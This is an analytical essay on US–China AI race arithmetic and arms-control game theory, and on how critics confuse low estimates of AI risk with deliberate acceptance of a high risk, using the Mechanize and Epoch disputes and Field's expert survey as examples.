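ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are about 6 to 7 months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. They can distill American models, copy methods that others have already proved, and use American chips that smugglers bring in. When the leader slows down, the follower therefore has less to copy:

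**lead after a slowdown = lead before − length of slowdown × (1 − share of it that the follower also loses)**

If the United States leads by 6.5 months, a one-year slowdown that doesn't affect China would leave the United States 5.5 months behind. If China loses half as much time, the United States stays ahead by about two weeks. A two-year slowdown would preserve a lead only if China lost nearly three-quarters as much time.

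ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with an American lead than many people think. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power, so a lab can give up a lot of computing power and fall only slightly behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that America had ten times as much computing power as China, which it equated to a lead of one to two years. At that rate, halving America's computing power would set it back roughly four to seven months. That would leave part of a one-year lead intact but could use up a six-month lead.

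This arithmetic also weakens the case for racing. Suppose American labs speed up by six months, and Chinese labs, by following them, speed up by three. The American lead grows from 6.5 months to 9.5, but China reaches the same level three months earlier than it would have. If America spends its whole lead on safety and launches just before China catches up, it has to launch three months sooner than if neither country had sped up.

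Aschenbrenner could answer that months with an advanced system are worth more than months spent waiting for one, as they are in Bostrom's timing model. In this example America gains three months with the system and loses six months of waiting. That might be a good trade if the lab stops to work on safety once it has the system. But a leader who believes that superintelligence will determine the course of the next century will find it very hard to stop with a rival nine months behind.

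Trying to stay ahead of rivals may also make them move faster. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner claims to describe. If China's leaders believe that America is about to gain a decisive military advantage, they have a strong reason to spend more and steal more. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's "race to the top", its plan to build leading models and show other companies that good safety practices can succeed commercially. He says that by competing to build the best model, Anthropic also pushes the other companies toward superintelligence.

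In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." He asks which abilities the lead would cover, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. His argument implies that the danger of losing the race needs as much evidence as the danger of AI itself, though it doesn't refute the fear of an authoritarian superpower.

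### When an agreement is better than a lead

The reason to race depends on what the rival will do. In an example with invented numbers, a country values winning at 100, sharing the technology at 50 and losing at 0. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of a catastrophe that ruins both is 20 percent. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, and the risk is 15 percent. If both slow down, they share the technology and the risk is 5 percent. The table gives each country's expected result for two views of how bad the catastrophe would be.

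| Value of a catastrophe | Both race | Both slow down | Race while the rival slows | Slow while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 0 | 37.5 | 55 | −30 |
| −500 | −60 | 22.5 | 10 | −75 |

In the first row, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 0, though each would get 37.5 if both slowed down. A verified agreement solves this if inspectors would catch cheating early enough for the other side to start racing again. Neither country can then expect to get the 55 by cheating, so slowing down becomes the better choice for both.

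In the second row, a country prefers to slow down if it expects its rival to do the same, and races only if it expects the rival to race. The two countries lack trust in this case. The technology is the same, but evidence of the danger has changed their choice.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express opinion piece about Amodei's September essay, describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that works out this problem more fully. In one of the preprint's four cases, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. The opinion piece says Amodei fears this case and tries to prevent it mainly with chip controls. In the preprint, this case ends when the country behind comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe. If the preprint is right, Amodei should put more effort into sharing incident evidence with Beijing, an idea that gets one sentence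 in his essay. Chip controls would still help by slowing a sprint.

Agreements can fail, though, if governments can't verify compliance. The American and Soviet governments could limit missiles partly because they could count them by satellite. Amodei cites those arms talks as a model for a speed limit on self-improvement, but from outside, a data center training a model's successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Inspectors could more easily confirm that a data center is idle, as Bostrom suggested. A complete pause on large training runs may be easier to verify than the moderate limit Amodei prefers, even though governments are less likely to accept it.

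Someone who worries about cheating can also see a lead as protection. If America is six months ahead and inspectors would uncover a secret program within three, it need not lose the race when a rival breaks an agreement. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, and to develop technology that would let countries that distrust each other verify a deal. They aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, but they want to prepare in case it becomes necessary.

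Negotiating an agreement is a better use of a lead than holding it until superintelligence arrives. One reason to negotiate early is that agreement gets harder as AI research speeds up, because three months of undetected cheating could then produce far more progress than three months of research does today.

### The talks with China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their Washington summit in September, they also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House promised another exchange by November.

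Neither leader accepted a slowdown. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He believed America was ahead by at least a year and didn't want to open up its technology. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run Global Times attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

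In November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. On November 16 the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes promises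 of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI, so they don't yet remove anyone's reason to race. The incident channel could still help, because each government would learn about failures in the other's labs and might take the danger more seriously. The China analyst Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for this to work, both countries first need rules that make their own companies report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling each other. In the same report, the former American security official Chris McGuire says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He thinks September's modest results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows for now.

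Trump cited America's lead as his reason for not opening up to China. Fist and colleagues hope that a larger lead would give America more leverage in negotiations, but it could also convince a president that he doesn't need to negotiate.

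## Why critics treated the two positions as one

When Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu announced Mechanize in April 2025, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the launch called it "broadly bad" that people had left a safety-focused organization to speed AI up. The post didn't discuss why they had done it, which might have been because they thought AI was safe or because they thought it was dangerous but worth the risk. Many later critics skipped that question too. Some people who tried to answer it, including a few of the founders' defenders, mixed the two positions together.

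### Money and trust

Barnett complained on the forum that a prominent effective altruist had called him a "sellout and traitor" on X simply because he had co-founded an AI startup. He meant Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause. Michael Dickens replied that the startup wasn't the reason. In his view, Barnett had taken money meant for AI safety and was allegedly using the results to do the opposite of what the funders wanted. Dickens first described the funders as wanting to slow AI down, but he corrected his comment after Chris Leong objected that they may only have wanted to understand AI trends without accidentally speeding AI up.

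Barnett denied the accusation. He said that Mechanize had separate funding, that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI down, and that as far as he knew, this was not a stated goal of the grant that funded his old job. He added that the company did not plan on "meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier work. Leong thought the word "meaningfully" left room for some use of them. But Dickens had already admitted that he didn't know what results Mechanize was using, so there was little evidence for the accusation.

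The complaint also had nothing to do with anyone's risk estimate. A donor who pays for forecasts to make AI safer would object to a forecaster using them to start a company that speeds AI up, whether the forecaster puts the risk at 1 percent or 30 percent. A commenter called TFD pointed out that someone who wants to slow AI down could break a commitment to funders just as easily.

This charge depends on what Epoch AI, the founders' former employer, promised its donors. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. One commenter noted that in February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025. It could therefore have spent donations after its leaders' views had changed, and the commenter asked whether an organization in that position should return the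 remaining money. Another asked whether 80,000 Hours should then refund its donors for its turn toward AI. The answers to these questions depend on when people changed their minds, not on whether they changed their view of the danger or of what was worth risking.

Leong's wider complaint was that Mechanize was a "major burning of the commons". Funders want forecasting organizations to employ people who disagree about AI risk, but will find this harder to support if the less worried employees leave to speed AI up. That harm is real, but if funders respond by hiring only people who share their worries, other people will have little reason to trust the resulting forecasts.

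Calling someone a "sellout" also accuses them of insincerity, of betraying their own principles for gain. Erich Grunewald checked the dictionary and concluded that the word didn't fit Barnett, who believed Mechanize was good for the world, or at least not bad. Another commenter pointed out that Barnett had been arguing publicly against a slowdown for at least two and a half years. Both are good answers to the accusation, and they would apply equally to someone who sincerely accepted a large risk.

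Grunewald then went too far by calling the dispute "more like a difference over empirical beliefs than a difference over fundamental values". The following month, in the thread under Katja Grace's post, Barnett wrote that his disagreements with others often came down to "values and not just facts". In trying to be fair to Barnett, Grunewald had described him as having only lowered his estimate of the risk.

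Another defender wrote that the founders didn't find the case for AI risk strong, "especially given the opportunity cost they see from leaving abundance on the table". This combines the two positions. Finding the case weak means lowering the risk estimate, while deciding that abundance outweighs the danger means accepting the risk, which the founders could do even if the case for danger were strong.

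### Kulveit's two explanations

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit attacked the founders' motives in late 2025, after they published their essay arguing that full automation is inevitable. He called it a fine example of what happens when "smart people do evil things" and then find clever reasons to see themselves as heroes. He guessed that people who stake their careers, money and status on making human labor worthless will try hard not to see that they have a choice.

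He also offered a different explanation. As he understood it, at least one of the founders didn't believe in consciousness but thought AIs would matter morally simply because they had goals. That person therefore welcomed succession by arbitrary AI agents and saw "the demise of humans as not a big deal".

Kulveit's description of the philosophy roughly matches Barnett's. Under Grace's post, Barnett had called himself a preference utilitarian and an illusionist about consciousness, someone who thinks that inner experience, as people usually imagine it, is an illusion. But Kulveit was wrong about Barnett's attitude to human deaths. Barnett had also written that the death of every human would be "a devastating tragedy", even if AI successors carried on.

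His two explanations are also in tension. A founder who sincerely thinks AI successors would be valuable has a reason to build AI even if he isn't deceiving himself. Someone replied to Kulveit that the founders had held similar views well before they started the company, so they couldn't have adopted them to justify it. Kulveit answered that their views had changed somewhat, and quoted Barnett's 2023 scenario, in which people lose power to AI and the outcome is very bad. He thought it was telling that Barnett saw ways to avoid this outcome in 2023 but the 2025 essay left them out.

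Barnett probably changed his mind about something after 2023. But he was already making a case for faster AI in February 2024, more than a year before Mechanize existed, so the reply to Kulveit is mostly right. The company is a poor explanation for views that came before it, though the founders' reasoning could still be biased.

Kulveit didn't discuss the simpler possibility that the founders thought a catastrophe was unlikely. Another commenter on the essay came closer to denying it. The founders had spent nearly the whole essay on inevitability and only a short final part on whether automation would be good. The commenter said people would argue this way if they "thought ASI [artificial superintelligence] was bad" and needed to excuse themselves for building it. That reading assumes the founders felt guilty about accepting a serious risk, when they may have thought the risk was low. In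 November the founders published a long attack on the case for catastrophe, which suggests they had left the danger out of the essay because they didn't find that case convincing.

### "Moderate accelerationists"

In a forum post, a writer called Remmelt said Anthropic's leading researchers had acted as "moderate accelerationists". A reader asked what that meant and offered three possible meanings. Anthropic might be acting as if human extinction were only somewhat bad, or as if the benefits of faster AI could outweigh the costs. Or about half of what it did might have sped AI up, contrary to its informal commitments.

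Remmelt replied that the researchers obviously had safety concerns and had tried to delay some releases, but he was describing their actions rather than their intentions. He rewrote his introduction to say that they acted "in effect as moderate accelerationists" while giving flawed safety reasons for their choices. Another commenter liked the distinction and added that "intent isn't magic".

This use of the word is reasonable once explained, but few readers will see the explanation. Many know the word from effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that wants AI to advance without restraint. According to the abstract of *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), a piece in *Science*, the movement's followers "often dismiss concerns about existential risk" and argue that stagnation is the greater danger. The abstract also combines the two positions,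 since a person who dismisses the risk thinks it is small, while a person who fears stagnation more could think the risk is very large. Neither description fits Amodei, who gave a 25 percent chance of things going really badly and argued for staying ahead of China partly for safety.

### Why the positions are easy to confuse

Critics treated the two positions as one mainly because both can lead to the same vote. Suppose two people count only present lives, so that a year's pause has to remove 0.76 percentage points of extinction risk to break even. One puts the risk at 2 percent and thinks a pause would remove a tenth of it, or 0.2 points. The other puts it at 20 percent and thinks a pause would remove a fortieth, or 0.5 points. (These figures are invented.) Both oppose the pause because the reduction they expect is too small. If new research then showed that a pause would remove a tenth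 of the risk, the second person should switch sides, because the gain would now be 2 points. The first had already assumed a tenth and would still oppose the pause.

People who favor speed also tend to give several reasons at once. Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, is an example. In a post that another commenter quoted on the forum, he said that he was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover, though he did worry about concentrated power and gradual disempowerment. That sounds like a lowered estimate, at least for takeover. But he also sounded willing to accept risk. On X he wrote, "I selfishly care about me, my friends and family benefitting from AI." He added that he would personally refuse to wait 100 years even if it cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15 percent to 1 percent.

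He could hold both positions. Nearly everyone alive today would die during a 100-year wait, so someone who counts only present lives should refuse it at almost any level of risk. His refusal therefore shows very little about how dangerous he thinks AI is. But he said he would seriously consider the wait if it cut the risk by a factor of 100, so he seems to give future people some weight.

The forum discussion of Sevilla's remarks moved quickly from his motives to his values to the facts, and any of the three could have been the real disagreement. One commenter said Sevilla had admitted to supporting Mechanize's work for selfish reasons, and wrongly believed that he had left Epoch to join Mechanize. Others debated whether someone working on AI may put their own family first. TFD answered that nothing Epoch did could help Sevilla's relatives without helping everyone else alive, so Sevilla was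 weighing present people against future ones. Another commenter pointed out that older relatives gain more than young people do if advanced AI arrives early. TFD eventually concluded that Sevilla's mistake, if he had made one, was in his analysis of AI.

Joint essays cause a similar problem. Barnett's views on AI successors appear in neither of the two essays he signed with Erdil and Besiroglu, but critics who know those views look for them there. Kulveit attributed them to "at least one" of the founders, but a less careful reader could attribute them to all three.

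Two people can give the same p(doom) and have completely different values. Under Grace's post, a commenter called lumpenspace gave two answers depending on what "doom" meant. If it meant "a boring, silent universe with no intelligence", he thought it was very unlikely with AGI and more likely without it. If it meant that humans would stop being the most intelligent species, he thought it was quite likely, and he didn't mind. He said he was glad that our australopithecine ancestors hadn't won their version of this fight. If a survey asked him only for a number, he could honestly give a very low one, and the survey would then group him with Belrose and Pope, who thought human extinction was unlikely and didn't hope for it.

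Critics also infer people's beliefs from their financial stakes. A stake is a good reason to check someone's argument more carefully, but it doesn't show which position they hold, because an investor in AI can profit by believing either that AI is safe or that it is dangerous but worth the risk.

Other behavior is just as hard to interpret. A commenter called Jono noted that people who might die before AGI arrives can arrange to have their bodies frozen in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Most accelerationists don't, and Jono took this as a sign that they weren't really thinking about where their efforts would lead. Barnett replied that he cared about basically everyone on Earth and couldn't persuade them all to sign up. He also wanted to spare people from growing old and sick. Someone who sincerely values the cures could give this answer whether he thinks the danger is high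 or low.

### Is the disagreement only about facts?

Some critics seem to assume that people who agreed on the risk would also agree on what to do. Grace comes close to assuming this in *Winning the power to lose*. She wrote that the stakes put most people on the same side, because everyone gains from a great future and from "not being dead". Barnett later quoted that sentence back to her.

Grace wrote "most of us", which allows for exceptions like lumpenspace. Another reader mentioned a different exception, accelerationists who might "run away with the whole game" and take the benefits for themselves. Her sentence is still true of nearly everybody, but people who want the same things can disagree about which gamble to take. Two people who hope for a great future and want to live may agree that the chance of extinction is 10 percent, and one may accept that risk while the other refuses. Barnett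 made a similar point when he asked how bad it would be if people's aging parents died because of a delay. Grace is right that the facts matter to everyone, but settling them would leave some of the disagreement in place.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace argued that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". She compared AI developers to chess champions who play chess as hard as they can at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. This argument works better on people whose values differ from hers, because it doesn't depend on their caring about anyone else. It could persuade someone who races out of fear of a rival, but would be less persuasive to someone who already knows the odds and considers them favorable.

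### Asking why someone wants speed

Häggström handled this better than most critics in writing about Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence. He was shocked by the paper and called its position abhorrent, but before attacking it he asked whether Bostrom had reached it by backing away from his view that AI could well cause human extinction, or by siding with "successionists", who want AIs to replace humanity. Häggström answered that "he does neither of those things". Bostrom still saw a serious danger and had calculated that the benefits to people now alive could outweigh it.

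Häggström questioned why Bostrom had left out future generations and the consent of the people at risk. These objections were more useful than evidence of danger, which would have been the right reply if Bostrom had lowered his risk estimate.

Häggström still wrote that Bostrom and Amodei had each published a paper arguing for "AI accelerationism", although Amodei's essay was mostly a list of dangers and his reasons for continuing AI development differed from Bostrom's. The label referred to the policy, and Häggström discussed the reasoning behind each paper separately.

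### When it is fair to group them

For some purposes the difference doesn't matter. A government trying to predict when AGI will arrive needs to know how much Mechanize speeds it up, which doesn't depend on the founders' private estimates of the risk. A critic who thinks an action is harmful can also oppose it without knowing why someone did it.

One commenter on the Mechanize launch proposed sorting the founders into three possible groups: those who knew their work was bad for the world and did it for personal gain, those who had talked themselves into thinking it was good, and those who had honestly come to believe it was good. This is a sensible way to decide how much to blame someone, but it groups a person who thinks the risk is tiny with one who thinks it is large and worth taking, as long as both reasoned honestly.

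Objections about consent also apply to both positions. In a comment on Grace's post, David Patterson imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with something that had a 10 percent chance of killing the girl and a 50 percent chance of extending her life to 200 years. On average the girl would gain many years, but her mother would be furious, and Patterson said he was upset with accelerationists for the same reasons. The mother would probably be furious even if the chance of death were 1 percent. A lower risk makes the injection less reckless, but it doesn't give anyone the right to inject the girl without her mother's consent.

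Grouping people this way works badly when a critic wants to change their minds or predict what they will do next. A critic who classed Amodei as an "accelerationist" in early 2026 would have had trouble predicting his call for a slowdown that September. He had always said the danger was serious, and he changed his advice when he came to think delay would help. Evidence that delay would help might not change the mind of someone who wants AI successors to inherit the world.

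### Lumping critics together

People who favor speed make the same mistake about their opponents. Barnett wrote that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value for many effective altruists, and he called some of their reactions "cult-like". Others in the same discussion were debating grant terms, trust between colleagues and the duties of former employees, and several thought Elmore had treated Barnett unfairly. Barnett later acknowledged that the term "cult-like" had probably made the argument needlessly heated.

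Barnett also mistook a disagreement about what a pause would do for a disagreement about values, much as his critics had misread him. Under Grace's post, he wrote that accepting a tiny increase in existential risk to save billions of lives would seem unreasonable only to people who thought existential risk was overwhelmingly more important than anything else, a worldview he called fairly unusual and arguably extreme. Greenblatt replied that people who want a pause don't think it would make a tiny difference. He thought a well-timed pause of five years or less could roughly halve the risk. Barnett then agreed that their main disagreement was probably about facts, since he doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would achieve much.

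Amodei did something similar in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Häggström objected to his description of "doomers" who run "sensationalistic social media accounts" and use language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. He wondered how anyone could discuss Amodei's own plan for "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" without sounding like a science fiction fan. His more serious complaint was that Amodei wrote of predictions that AI will "inevitably" destroy humanity, when many of the people he was answering claim only that it might. Amodei also wrote that people who don't build AI every day badly misjudge how often neat theories about it turn out to be wrong. Häggström thought Amodei owed the public an explanation if his experience had shown him why this theory was wrong.

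### What surveys show

The anecdotes can't show how often a low risk estimate goes with a preference for speed. The best available evidence is a small survey of AI experts by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Two-thirds came from academics and about a tenth from safety researchers.

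Field asked when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Twenty-three percent answered "as fast as possible", 28 percent said soon but not that fast, 42 percent said eventually but not soon, and 7 percent said never. Among the safety researchers, 75 percent chose "eventually, but not soon". In industry, 36 percent wanted AGI as fast as possible.

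These preferences were strongly related to how serious people thought the risk was. When asked to rate, from 1 to 5, the statement that someone could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, those who wanted AGI soon gave it an average of 3.4, while those who never wanted it gave it 1.8. So a critic who guesses that an AI expert in favor of going faster isn't very worried will probably be right more often than wrong.

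But the guess will often be wrong. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51 percent wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible. If the same people answered both questions, at least 28 percent gave both answers. Some of them may have accepted a serious risk, while others may consider a 1 percent chance of catastrophe low but still enough to be concerned about. None of the statements Field asked people to rate gives a probability, so their answers don't show who belongs to which group.

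The survey gives little sign that concern for AI minds makes experts want AGI sooner. Fifty-seven percent agreed that some current or future AIs may have welfare that people should care about, but this belief had almost no correlation with their preferred date for AGI (−0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1). The belief may lead some people to want AGI sooner and others later, since someone who thinks AIs can suffer might want to wait until people know how to treat them well.

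A survey of effective altruists provides similar evidence. About 22 percent of respondents agreed that most of the expected value of the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings, and 47 percent disagreed. Agreement was higher among those who considered AI risk a top priority, with about 37 percent agreeing and 30 percent disagreeing. One commenter had told Barnett that valuing digital minds this highly could be a reason for caution, because even if AIs should inherit the future, people could take more time to give them better characters and a more peaceful world to live in.

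AI Impacts has run much larger surveys of machine learning researchers. According to Field's summary, roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10 percent. This shows that high estimates are common among people who work on AI, but not how many of them want to slow it down.

Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted for his survey replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so. The survey came out in January 2025, well before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also covers AI experts in general, and a pattern among NeurIPS authors may not hold for a group as unusual as former safety researchers who favor speed.

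### The argument of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and a public argument over p(doom) followed. Researchers had long disputed this number among themselves, but now a much larger audience encountered it, often without being told what it measured. The Axios explainer from that month, for example, put two very different estimates near each other without giving a time period for either.

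A p(doom) also can't explain why one person leaves an AI company and another stays to run it. Amodei had given his 25 percent estimate a year earlier and was still building more powerful models. When he called for a slowdown that same September, he gave no new estimate, but cited how fast AI was improving and what a delay could now achieve.
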